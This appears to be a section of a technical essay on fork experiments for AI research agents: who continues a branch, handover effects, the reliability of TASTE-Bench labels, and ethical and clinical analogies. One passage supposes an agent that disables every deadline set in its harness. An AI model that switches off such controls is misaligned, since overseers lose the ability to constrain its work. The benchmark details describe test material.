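*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) tested how 15 open-weight models cope with reasoning that isn't their own or doesn't belong to the problem. In the recoverability test, a model starts on a problem it can solve. The researchers cut off its reasoning, insert a passage from its reasoning about a different problem, and let it continue. On mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts, the models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time. On coding problems, they did so 59.1% of the time.

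Stronger models weren't reliably better at recovering. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score on the mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. An experimenter therefore can't assume that the strongest available reference is the best at taking over.

The guidability test uses problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts. The model receives the first 20 to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning and has to finish it. On the mathematics problems shared by all ten tested models, no model solved more than 9.2%. Some of these successes were probably easy, since 18.6% of the guiding passages in the wider test already contained the correct answer. A weak model can therefore fail even when it continues from a good starting point.

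Two further checks suggest that the content of the inherited reasoning matters more than who wrote it. Distracting passages written by other models did about as much harm as those written by the model itself. When the models received a stronger model's reasoning on problems they could already solve, they solved at least 98% of them. But these checks used single chains of reasoning, without the files and experiments that a research agent leaves behind.

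### Taking over a long task

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model take over coding tasks from a weaker one. They tested two pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points.

| Who does the work | Claude pair | GPT-5.6 pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 |
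| Stronger model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 |
| Stronger model takes over, with the files and full transcript | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| Stronger model takes over, with the files only | 72.4 | 79.7 |

With the full transcript, the stronger GPT model scored 16.2 points below its own result. Removing the transcript recovered 12.2 of those points. In the Claude pair, removing it recovered only 3.2 of the 10.0 points lost, so most of that loss came from something other than the transcript, perhaps faulty edits in the files. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised its success rate by about one point.

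In a fork experiment, anyone who continues the project has to deal with its faulty files, so the files' effect belongs in the branch value. The harm from reading the transcript isn't evidence about the direction, because it depends on how the experimenter hands over the work.

A transcript can do harm by passing on habits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) swapped models partway through series of shopping, travel-planning and search tasks. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned the budget and checked its choices more often than the 4-billion-parameter version. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. Inheriting a weaker model's history lowered performance even among runs with the same earlier successes and failures.

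A reference agent that reads the agent's full transcript may therefore start to work like that agent. Its scores would then move closer to the self-continuation scores, and the kernel would look worse than it should. Summaries reduced the copying in Choi and colleagues' tests. When the larger model received a summary of the smaller model's history instead of the full text, its average score rose from 23.7 to 29.9, still below its score when it worked alone.

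KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, come closest to testing a handover between copies of the same model. They interrupted Qwen3.6-27B at 181 points in 75 coding tasks and had the same model take over in a new session. It solved 46.4% with the files alone, 52.5% with a full record of the earlier work, and 51.4% with a summary. With the files alone, it also needed more than twice as many actions and observations as with the full record. These figures don't include a comparison with uninterrupted work, so they don't measure the full effect of a takeover.

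At 61 of the 181 points, the files already contained a working solution. Given only the files, the new session broke seven of these solutions. *Do Not Restart* (2026) describes a related danger, that an agent taking over after a payment but before the receipt goes out may pay the invoice again. In a research project, the equivalent would be repeating an expensive training run.

The best way to hand over work depends on which agent receives it. When Ganz and colleagues had the weaker model take over from the stronger one, removing the transcript lowered the weaker model's success rate by about five points in both pairs. Structured notes may be a reasonable compromise. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), such notes helped all six receiving models find earlier evidence and helped most of them continue the work.

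### When a handover changes the verdict

A handover that lowers both branches by the same amount doesn't affect the decision contrast. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) give some reason to expect this in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They tested every pairing of nine models, where one model wrote a conversation up to the last turn and another wrote the last turn. Success at following instructions changed by between −8 and +13 percentage points compared with a conversation that the finishing model wrote alone.

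A sum of two numbers, one for the model that wrote the beginning and one for the model that finished, explains 70 to 74% of the variation in these effects. Both branches of a fork have the same beginning and the same finisher, so effects of this form would cancel when the branches are compared. But the conversations in the experiment contained no competing options, so it can't show how often the effects are equal for both branches of a fork.

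KC and Budathoki's results suggest that the effect of a handover often differs between options. When Qwen took over just after the first edit, the full record raised its success rate by only 1.3 points. When it took over after a failed test and an attempted repair, the record added 12.9 points, although there were only 31 such cases. A poor handover will therefore probably lower the success rate more for an option that continues half-finished debugging than for one that starts something new.

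### Labels from recorded runs

The other problem is whether a label earned under one continuer applies to another. TASTE-Bench, the benchmark that Pan and colleagues built from old records, depends on labels transferring in this way. (It is separate from both TASTE and TasteVal.) In each of its 502 questions, a model sees the task, the run up to a fork and two directions, and has to pick the direction that did better in the recorded outcomes.

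The 390 software-engineering questions were built from runs by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The 112 research questions were built from runs by DeepSeek V3, Claude Opus 4, and Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4. The research labels therefore record what worked for models from 2024 and 2025, and newer agents may succeed in directions where these models failed.

This matters most for the 330 "detour" questions, which come from single runs in which the agent failed at one direction and then succeeded with another, so the abandoned direction becomes the wrong answer. Suppose the agent in the running example writes a kernel, gets an error message, gives up and finishes with a sweep. The sweep becomes the right answer, even if a better programmer would have fixed the kernel in an hour. The label would then include self-continuation's penalty on directions the agent can't yet carry out.

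Many detour labels will hold for any agent. In one research question, the agent has to find the formula behind a table of numbers. It first tries to account for the remaining error with a straight line, which doesn't fit, and then finds that a cosine fits every row. A more skilled agent couldn't have made the straight line fit.

Labels from pairs of runs can depend on execution too. In another research question, the agent has to repair a language model with damaged word embeddings. The labelled direction is to retrain the embeddings, which reduced the loss to 7.38, compared with 10.15 for rescaling them. Earlier attempts at training had timed out, and an agent that never got the training to run would have done better by rescaling.

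### Could the checks catch a failure of execution?

GPT-5.6 Sol picked the candidate forks. For pairs of runs, it was instructed to reject a fork if the outcomes differed mainly because of a typo, a crash, luck or generally poor execution. The instructions for detours had no such rule. They required an observed failure, such as an error message, and two directions that a competent engineer might have chosen, so the failed kernel would qualify.

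Four other models then filtered the questions in two stages.

1. They saw only the descriptions of the two directions. If all four picked the labelled direction, Pan and colleagues discarded the question as too easy.
2. They saw the full record, including the outcomes, and said which option had produced the better result. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if all four picked the labelled direction.

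The first filter may even raise the share of labels that depend on poor execution. If a good idea failed because the agent coded it badly, judges who see only the idea's description will tend to prefer it and so disagree with the label, and the filter then keeps the question.

The second filter checks what happened in the recorded runs, not what another agent could have achieved, but it can still catch some doubtful labels. In an earlier version of the process, it removed a question about two ways of attacking an image classifier, where the more successful method had lost only because it later timed out. The judges could see that this method had been working well before the fork, but they would have no such evidence for a kernel that crashes on its first run.

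For the human review, two people each judged 100 questions after reading summaries of what had happened. They could choose either direction, or answer that neither was meaningfully better or that the choice didn't explain the difference in outcome. Pan and colleagues left out 28 of the 200 judgments because the reviewer expressed no clear preference. Of the other 172, 170 matched the label, which gives the reported 98.8% agreement.

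The excluded "unclear" answers are the ones a reviewer would give on noticing that poor execution had decided the outcome. Counting all 28 as disagreements would put agreement at 85%. That would be too harsh, because the filters had already rejected 30 of the 100 questions, and many of the unclear answers may have been about those. Even perfect agreement would show only that people read the recorded outcomes the same way, because the reviewers didn't see anyone else attempt the abandoned direction.

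The models' answers don't settle the question either. On the engineering questions, 14 models averaged 58.1% on pairs of runs and 35.9% on detours. Labels that depend on poor execution could cause this gap, because a model that sensibly prefers the kernel would be marked wrong. Pan and colleagues say detours are harder because the model has to recognise a mistake before the original agent did. On the research questions, the two averages were almost the same, at 50.9% and 50.8%.

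### Does the advice help a different agent?

Pan and colleagues also tested whether the labels help an agent that didn't produce the runs. They gave Qwen3.6-27B 41 coding tasks, along with notes on forks that earlier agents had met. Each note described the situation, the direction to avoid and the direction to take. With the labelled directions as advice, the success rate rose from 14.6% to 39.0%, or ten more tasks solved.

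This is evidence that information from one agent's runs can help another, but only partial evidence that the verdicts transfer, because the advice came from earlier runs on the same tasks. One piece of advice was to replace a particular check in the test code because it no longer suited the new configurations. Advice like that includes part of the solution, so it doesn't test whether a general preference for one kind of direction would carry over to a new task.

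The notes also told Qwen to run tests and fix any failures before submitting, which could have helped regardless of which directions they recommended. In another condition, a trained model chose the advice, and its choice matched the labelled direction at only 77 of the 98 forks. Qwen still solved 33.7% of the tasks. The wrong advice may have concerned unimportant forks, or some of the benefit may have come from the rest of the notes. Repeating the experiment with the same instructions but every pair of directions reversed would help distinguish these explanations.

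None of the 41 tasks was a research task. Qwen3.6-27B is also probably a weaker programmer than GPT-5.5, so if GPT-5.5 couldn't carry out a direction, Qwen probably couldn't either. The test therefore can't show which labels a stronger agent would reverse.

### A crossed design

None of these experiments varies both the option and the continuing agent from the same starting point. A crossed design varies both by forcing an action and swapping the model for everything that follows, which Shah defines as separate interventions.

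1. Save the agent's work at the fork, and write a handover package with the files, the results so far, the remaining budget and short factual notes.
2. Let the agent finish both branches from its own restored conversation, without interruption.
3. Give the package to a fresh copy of the agent, with the same model and settings, and let it finish both branches.
4. Give the same package to the reference agent and let it finish both branches.
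5. Repeat each of the six combinations and average the scores.

The fresh copy serves as the control because it has the same skills as the agent, so any difference between their average scores, beyond chance, must come from the handover. The copy has to receive the package instead of the agent's exact conversation, because restoring the full conversation would put it in the same position as the original, leaving no handover effect to measure.

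The table gives invented results for five forks. Each cell shows the value of the first option minus the value of the second.

| Options at the fork | Agent carries on | Fresh copy takes over | Reference agent takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a kernel or sweep schedules | 0.15 − 0.57 = −0.42 | 0.14 − 0.56 = −0.42 | 0.66 − 0.59 = +0.07 |
| Repair a half-written data filter or start a new one | 0.60 − 0.45 = +0.15 | 0.35 − 0.44 = −0.09 | 0.50 − 0.62 = −0.12 |
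| Clean the data or enlarge the model | 0.55 − 0.30 = +0.25 | 0.54 − 0.29 = +0.25 | 0.75 − 0.52 = +0.23 |
| Check a surprising result or build on it | 0.50 − 0.20 = +0.30 | 0.49 − 0.20 = +0.29 | 0.97 − 0.96 = +0.01 |
| Change the optimizer or the architecture | 0.00 − 0.00 = 0.00 | 0.00 − 0.00 = 0.00 | 0.45 − 0.15 = +0.30 |

In the choice between the kernel and the sweep, the fresh copy does almost as well as the agent on both branches, so the handover has little effect. The reference agent does far better with the kernel, so the agent's verdict reflects its own weak execution, and a label from its runs shouldn't be used to grade a stronger agent.

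The agent does better when it repairs its existing filter, but a fresh copy of the agent does better when it writes a new one. The two have identical skills, so the handover caused the repair's loss of 0.25. The reference agent also does better with a new filter, perhaps for the same reason. Without the fresh copy as a control, an experimenter might conclude that the stronger reference agent had exposed the repair as a bad decision.

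**Data or model size.** Cleaning the data comes out ahead by about the same margin with all three continuers, so this label is the safest in the table to reuse, at least for agents with skills similar to those of the two tested.

When the reference agent takes over, the choice between checking the result and building on it makes little difference, because that agent succeeds on nearly every rollout either way (saturation). The original agent should still check the result, because doing so greatly improves its own chances of success.

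**Optimizer or architecture.** The agent never succeeds, so its runs don't show which direction is better. The reference agent's runs favour the optimizer. We don't know whether a third agent's runs would too, since only the reference agent has had any successes.

Showing that a contrast depends on the continuer can take fewer rollouts than establishing the reference agent's verdict. At the kernel fork, the two contrasts differ by 0.49. Detecting that difference would take about 27 rollouts for each combination of option and continuer, based on extending the earlier sample-size formula to the difference between two contrasts. Confirming the reference agent's lead of 0.07 would take about 750 rollouts of each branch. At the filter fork, the handover changes the contrast by 0.24, and detecting that effect would take about 130 rollouts for each combination.

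An experimenter should compare the branch values as well as the contrasts. Suppose a worse handover package lowers the fresh copy's kernel score from 0.15 to 0.12 and its sweep score from 0.57 to 0.54. The contrast is still −0.42, but the kernel score has fallen by a fifth and the sweep score by only about a twentieth. If the reference agent would have scored 0.675 on the kernel and 0.60 on the sweep without a handover, the same proportional losses would lower those scores to 0.54 and 0.57. The handover would have reversed the reference agent's verdict from the kernel to the sweep, even though the fresh copy's contrast hadn't changed.

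The experimenter can't just add these losses back, because the reference agent may lose more or less than the fresh copy. It is safer to improve the package on pilot forks until the fresh copy does about as well as the original agent on both branches. As a further check, the experimenter can give the reference agent only the files in some rollouts and the files with notes in others. If the verdict changes with the package, it depends on the handover and isn't yet a reliable judgment of the two directions.

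## Which continuation fits which purpose?

A developer who plans to let the agent in the running example work alone needs to know what happens when the agent writes the kernel. If a laboratory wants the agent's suggestions but will have its own engineers do the work, it needs to know what happens when those engineers write the kernel. The developer and the laboratory could therefore fork the same run at the same point and correctly reach opposite verdicts.

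| Purpose | Who should carry on | Main way the score misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what an agent will achieve alone | The agent, with the tools, budget and stopping rule it will really have | Readers mistake poor execution for a poor idea |
| Judge research judgment apart from coding skill | The agent decides and a fixed executor writes the code | Ideas that suit the executor score too well |
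| Train the agent | A recent frozen copy of the agent | Scores go out of date, and the agent may stop practising hard directions |
| Forecast what a more capable successor could do | Several reference agents of increasing strength | The successor may have different strengths from all of them |
| Advise a laboratory | The people or agents who will do the work there | With few participants, the result depends on who they were |

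### Predicting what the agent will achieve alone

The agent's future results depend on its own later choices, so it should finish the branches itself under realistic conditions. If the project will allow four attempts and keep the one with the best validation score, the experiment should do the same.

A prediction of the agent's score also has to include how often the agent picks each option. Forcing each option in the experiment gives scores of 0.15 for the kernel and 0.57 for the sweep, but in real work the agent chooses for itself. If it picks the kernel 30% of the time, its expected score at this fork is 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.57 = 0.44.

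The 0.15 applies to one version of one agent. A manager who takes it as an estimate for kernel work in general might cancel a project that an engineer on staff could finish.

### Judging decisions apart from code

A fixed executor gives every agent under test the same programmer. If only the choice at the fork should count, one reference agent should also make the later decisions for every agent. Otherwise an agent that chooses well at the fork but later misreads its results gets a low score for a good choice.

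An executor can also try the options that an agent rejected, which an ordinary run never does. In *rTaste* (2026), an agent starts from a recent paper, proposes five inexpensive experiments and ranks them, and a separate executor then attempts all five. The agent's top-ranked experiment matched the auditors' favorite more often than a random pick would have, but there was no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had proposed first. The ranking therefore added nothing detectable, though this doesn't show that agents lack judgment, because they may propose their best idea first.

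The executor's abilities still affect every score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore describe their compute multiplier as relative to the tasks, the compute budget, the Coder and the skill of their human experts. Changing any of these can change a model's multiplier and the trend across models. They also point out that a multiplier of 2 means reaching a score in half the time on the same hardware, not in the same time on half the hardware. Scores from a fork experiment that measures research judgment need a similar description.

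### Keeping a training signal up to date

The training gradient depends on what the agent would do next, so the agent, or a recent frozen copy, should carry on. *CIPO* (2026) also takes this approach. Its agents can call single tools or ready-made skills that chain several tools. At the first point in a run where both are possible, the method switches from one to the other and lets the same agent finish.

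Every update makes the earlier scores a little older. Yang and Huang (2026), in *When Does Action Credit Need Updating?*, studied when this matters. Let d_a(s) be the chance that the old agent reaches situation s after option a. Let B(s) be the change in expected score if the updated agent makes the one choice at s and the old agent does everything after it. To a first approximation, the update changes the contrast between options a and b by the sum, over all later situations s, of

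[d_a(s) − d_b(s)] × B(s).

This resembles the performance difference lemma, but it uses the situations that the old agent reaches, so an experimenter can estimate it from old rollouts. If both branches reach a situation equally often, an improvement there cancels out of the contrast. In the running example, suppose an update raises the share of correct kernels from 20% to 30%. That step occurs only in the kernel branch, where the improvement adds 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.075, so the contrast moves from −0.42 to −0.345 and the sweep still scores higher.

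Yang and Huang tested the idea in simulated workflows of 6 to 12 steps. Excluding reversals too small to matter, small updates to the agent reversed none of 864 pairwise rankings of options, and moderate updates reversed one. The location of a change mattered more than its overall size. Updates of equal size shifted the contrasts between options much more when they affected situations that only one branch usually reached.

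They found a similar pattern after actually training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on customer-service tasks, which raised its success rate from 36.8% to 44.2%. An estimate based on the formula had a correlation of 0.58 with the size of the real shifts in the contrasts, while the overall difference between the two versions had a correlation of 0.21.

They then built a rule for when to reuse an old comparison, correct it using old rollouts, or run new rollouts. It chose about as well as a simpler rule based on the gap between the options, but needed an average of 286 new tool steps instead of 472. It settled 78% of cases without new rollouts after ordinary updates, but only 44% after updates that targeted the differences between branches.

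A developer can therefore probably keep most scores through several small updates, but should rescore the kernel fork once the agent has practiced writing kernels a lot. Reversals may be more common in research runs, because they last far longer than 12 steps. Rescoring also doesn't stop the agent from avoiding kernels before it has learned to write them.

### Forecasting a successor

The closest substitute for running a future agent is to have several existing agents of increasing strength finish the same two branches. If the sweep leads by 0.42 with one release, 0.24 with the next and 0.05 with the latest, a developer could reasonably expect the kernel to overtake it soon. A single strong reference can't show such a trend. But even with flawless code, the kernel would be worth only 0.75. A future agent might also have time to try both ideas, in which case the choice would hardly matter.

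Models improve so fast that any one reference soon becomes a poor guide. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before. At that rate, a model released six months later would need about a quarter of the compute to reach the same score. But final scores within the full budget, measured as improvement over a naive solution, doubled only every 14.6 months, a gain of about a third in six months. A forecast of how quickly a successor will reach a result can therefore differ greatly from a forecast of how good its final result will be. Both trends come from models working with a fixed Coder, so they don't show how fast kernel-writing improves.

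Best-of-n continuation can hint at whether a direction is feasible. If the current agent produces a working kernel in one of 32 attempts, it can sometimes succeed in that direction, although this doesn't show how much further training would help.

### Advising people who will do the work

*rTaste* cites a 2026 risk assessment in which METR, an independent evaluator, saw no sign that four frontier AI laboratories let their internal agents decide what to study or how to spend money. Where people make those decisions, an agent's preferred direction is only advice, and the value of that advice depends on what the laboratory's staff and tools can do with it.

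The people who will do the work, or a similar group, should therefore finish the branches. If the laboratory can choose whom to assign, a separate score for each type of researcher is more useful than an average over the staff. In the earlier example, the kernel was worth 0.71 to a specialist and 0.15 to anyone else, while the sweep was worth 0.60 to everyone. The best advice is therefore to write the kernel if a specialist is free and otherwise to run the sweep. If an agent will do the laboratory's coding, that agent should finish the branches.

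### Professor Procrastinate

Ethicists have long disagreed about how to judge an option that the chooser would handle badly. PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics*, part of an online index of philosophy, describes the typical case. Doing something well would be best, not doing it would be second best, and doing it badly would be worst. The person could do it well but would in fact do it badly. The kernel roughly fits this pattern. A correct kernel is worth 0.75, the sweep 0.57 and a faulty kernel nothing, and the agent gets four kernels out of five wrong. (These philosophers weren't writing about research agents. The applications to the kernel are an extension made here and not part of their arguments.)

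The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Jackson and Pargetter (1986) took up in *Oughts, options, and actualism* from earlier work by the philosopher Holly Smith. Procrastinate is invited to write a review. The best thing he could do is accept and write it. If he declines, someone else will write a worse one. If he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, although he could. Should he accept?

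Actualists such as Jackson and Pargetter think Procrastinate should decline. They value an option by "what would in fact be the case were the agent to perform it", including what the agent would do later. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. As Timmerman and Cohen explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), both sides can agree about what he could do and what he would do, but they disagree about which of these facts determines what he ought to do.

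Possibilists object that actualism excuses people too easily, since Procrastinate escapes a duty merely by being unreliable. Actualism can even recommend wrongdoing. Suppose a murderer could refrain from killing anyone, but will in fact kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he should kill one person today.

Suppose an agent would get 90% of kernels right if it ran its tests after every edit, but it habitually skips them and gets only 20% right. Under self-continuation, the sweep is the better choice, and the agent gets full credit for choosing it. The score is correct as a prediction, but as a grade it rewards the agent for avoiding a direction that is a bad choice only because the agent is careless. This objection is weaker if the agent lacks the skill. Timmerman and Cohen note that a person may also fail through ignorance or clumsiness, but that most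 of the dispute is about flaws of character.

Actualists object that possibilism can lead to the worst outcome. If Procrastinate accepts because he ought to accept and write, but doesn't write, nobody gets a review. A friend who knows his habits would surely tell him to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman replies that good advice can differ from what a person ought to do. If a child always does the opposite of what he's told, and lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right. Other possibilists say that Procrastinate has a duty to accept and write, and also a conditional duty to decline if he isn't going to write.

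An agent that chooses the kernel because of a reference agent's score faces the same bad outcome. Feldman's reply suggests keeping grades separate from advice, so that a developer can consider the kernel the better direction and still tell this agent to run the sweep.

Reference continuation goes further than possibilism, which counts only what Procrastinate himself could do, not what a more diligent colleague would do. The agent writes a correct kernel in one attempt out of five, so a possibilist could count that among its options. If the agent could never write one, a possibilist would leave it out, but a strong reference agent might still write it and so earn the branch a high score.

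Possibilism also gives people no reason to guard against their own weaknesses. Timmerman and Cohen describe Apathetic Andy, who could give money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the ethicist Peter Singer. He will give only if he reads Singer, but possibilism permits either choice because the best outcome is possible after both. The same problem arises if the agent can start on the kernel at once or write thorough tests first. A flawless engineer would score 0.75 either way, so using one as the continuation gives a contrast of zero. But if the tests raise the agent's own share of correct kernels from 20% to 60%, they raise its value from 0.15 to 0.45, a gain that only self-continuation measures.

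### Which options belong in the comparison?

Jackson and Pargetter hold that Procrastinate ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and write. He can't do both, but in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they argue that he can still do everything he ought. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write it, so the reason to decline would disappear. The two duties come from comparing different sets of options. Declining is better than accepting if those are the only options, while accepting and writing is the best complete course of action. In another passage, quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they treat the choice of which options to compare as separate from how to value them.

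Grouping options carelessly can make a poor one look right, which Timmerman and Cohen call the lumping problem. For example, an experimenter might compare writing the kernel with not writing it, and leave the agent free to do anything else in the second case. If the agent would then waste its budget and score 0.05, writing the kernel looks right because it scores 0.15, even though the agent could have run the sweep and scored 0.57. A decision contrast should therefore compare two named options.

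A middle position, securitism, considers only what the chooser can now secure. On this view, Procrastinate should accept if a firm decision today would lead him to write the review, even if he would otherwise accept with no intention of writing. He should decline if he would put it off no matter what he decided today. A person can secure an outcome without planning every step in advance. The philosopher Douglas Portmore's example is a student who can secure a PhD before she is able to plan a thesis on ideas she hasn't studied.

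Suppose the agent would normally keep debugging the kernel until its budget ran out. Before starting, it can set a rule in the harness that ends the kernel work at a fixed time and leaves the rest of the budget for a sweep. If the tests reliably identify a working kernel and the late sweep is still worth 0.55, this plan is worth 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.59, slightly more than the ordinary sweep. An intention to stop wouldn't count if the agent would ignore it. An experimenter can test the plan by adding "kernel with an enforced deadline" to the options at the fork and letting the agent finish that branch. Under securitism, the experimenter therefore needs a better list of options, but the agent should still carry on from the fork.

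Critics answer that securitism also excuses people whose bad habits are strong enough. An agent that disabled every deadline would again get credit for avoiding the kernel. Timmerman and Cohen report no consensus on which view is right. Their own proposal uses two senses of "ought". Timmerman says one of them, the practical "ought", takes a person's shortcomings into account, so it can recommend a wrong act now to prevent a worse one later. A developer can likewise report two figures, one for what the agent would achieve and one for what a reference agent would achieve. The ethical dispute matters when someone has to decide which figure to use in praising or blaming the agent.

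### What medical statisticians specify

Medicine has the same problem, because the benefit of a drug started today may depend on how doctors treat the patient next year. The medical counterpart of a continuation policy is a dynamic treatment regime, which Murphy (2003) defines in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* as a list of rules, one for each point in time, for adjusting treatment to the patient's changing condition.

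The statistician James Robins developed models that compare different treatments now for patients with the same history, given a specified regime afterwards. Moodie, Richardson and Stephens (2007), in *Demystifying Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, explain two such comparisons, both of which assume the best possible treatment from the next decision on. Written as branch values, with h for the patient's history and "opt" for the best later regime, they are

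blip(h, a) = Q(h, a; opt) − Q(h, ref; opt)

regret(h, a) = max_b Q(h, b; opt) − Q(h, a; opt).

The blip is the expected gain from treatment a over a reference treatment, such as a placebo or standard care. The regret, which Murphy uses, is the expected loss from choosing a instead of the best current treatment. Moodie and colleagues show that either can be calculated from the other. Both approaches are still among the standard methods, according to *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025).

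In the running example, the sweep is the reference treatment and a flawless engineer is the best later regime, so the kernel's blip is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. The sweep's regret is also 0.15, and the kernel's is zero. The same comparison gives +0.075 if the reference agent carries on and −0.42 if the agent does, so the effect of choosing the kernel depends on the continuation policy.

Without further assumptions, data can't show the effect of a regime that nobody followed. Moodie and colleagues used records of about 2,100 HIV-positive men to study when to start the drug AZT. In those records, no man who started it stopped within the first year, so they couldn't show the effect of stopping that early. Nobody has carried on flawlessly from a research fork either, so an experimenter who reports a value for perfect continuation should label it as an estimate and explain the assumptions behind it.

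### Assignment and adherence

Researchers who run clinical trials make a similar distinction when patients don't take their medicine. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of assigning patients to a treatment, whether or not they take it. The per-protocol effect, as the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán defines it, is the effect researchers would have found if everyone had fully followed the protocol.

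The two can differ greatly. In the Women's Health Initiative trial, assignment to oestrogen plus progestin raised the rate of breast cancer by 25%. By one estimate, the increase would have been 68% if every woman had followed the protocol. Both figures are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 1 to 54% and 24 to 128%. A woman who intends to take the hormones as prescribed needs the 68% estimate.

Assigning the agent to the kernel instead of the sweep lowers its chance of success by 0.42. If both were implemented correctly, the kernel would raise it by 0.15. In a talk summarised by Rethinking Clinical Trials, Hernán points out that trials of the same treatment can find different assignment effects if patients adhere differently. Self-continuation can likewise give different contrasts for two agents with the same two ideas.

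Hernán also warns against naive per-protocol analyses. Comparing only the patients who took their medicine can mislead, because they may have been healthier from the start. Similarly, an experimenter shouldn't estimate a kernel's value from only the forks where the agent got one working, since kernels may have been easiest to write there. It is better to have a capable executor attempt the kernel at every fork.

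The analogy is limited because many patients could take their tablets if they decided to, while an agent may be unable to write a correct kernel however hard it tries. Trial reports are still a good model for reporting fork experiments. A report should include the effect under each later regime and how often the assigned treatment actually happened. For the running example, it could read: "The kernel scored 0.42 below the sweep when the agent carried on and 0.075 above it when the reference agent did, with the same tools and budget in both cases. The agent produced a correct kernel in 20% of rollouts and the reference agent in 90%."
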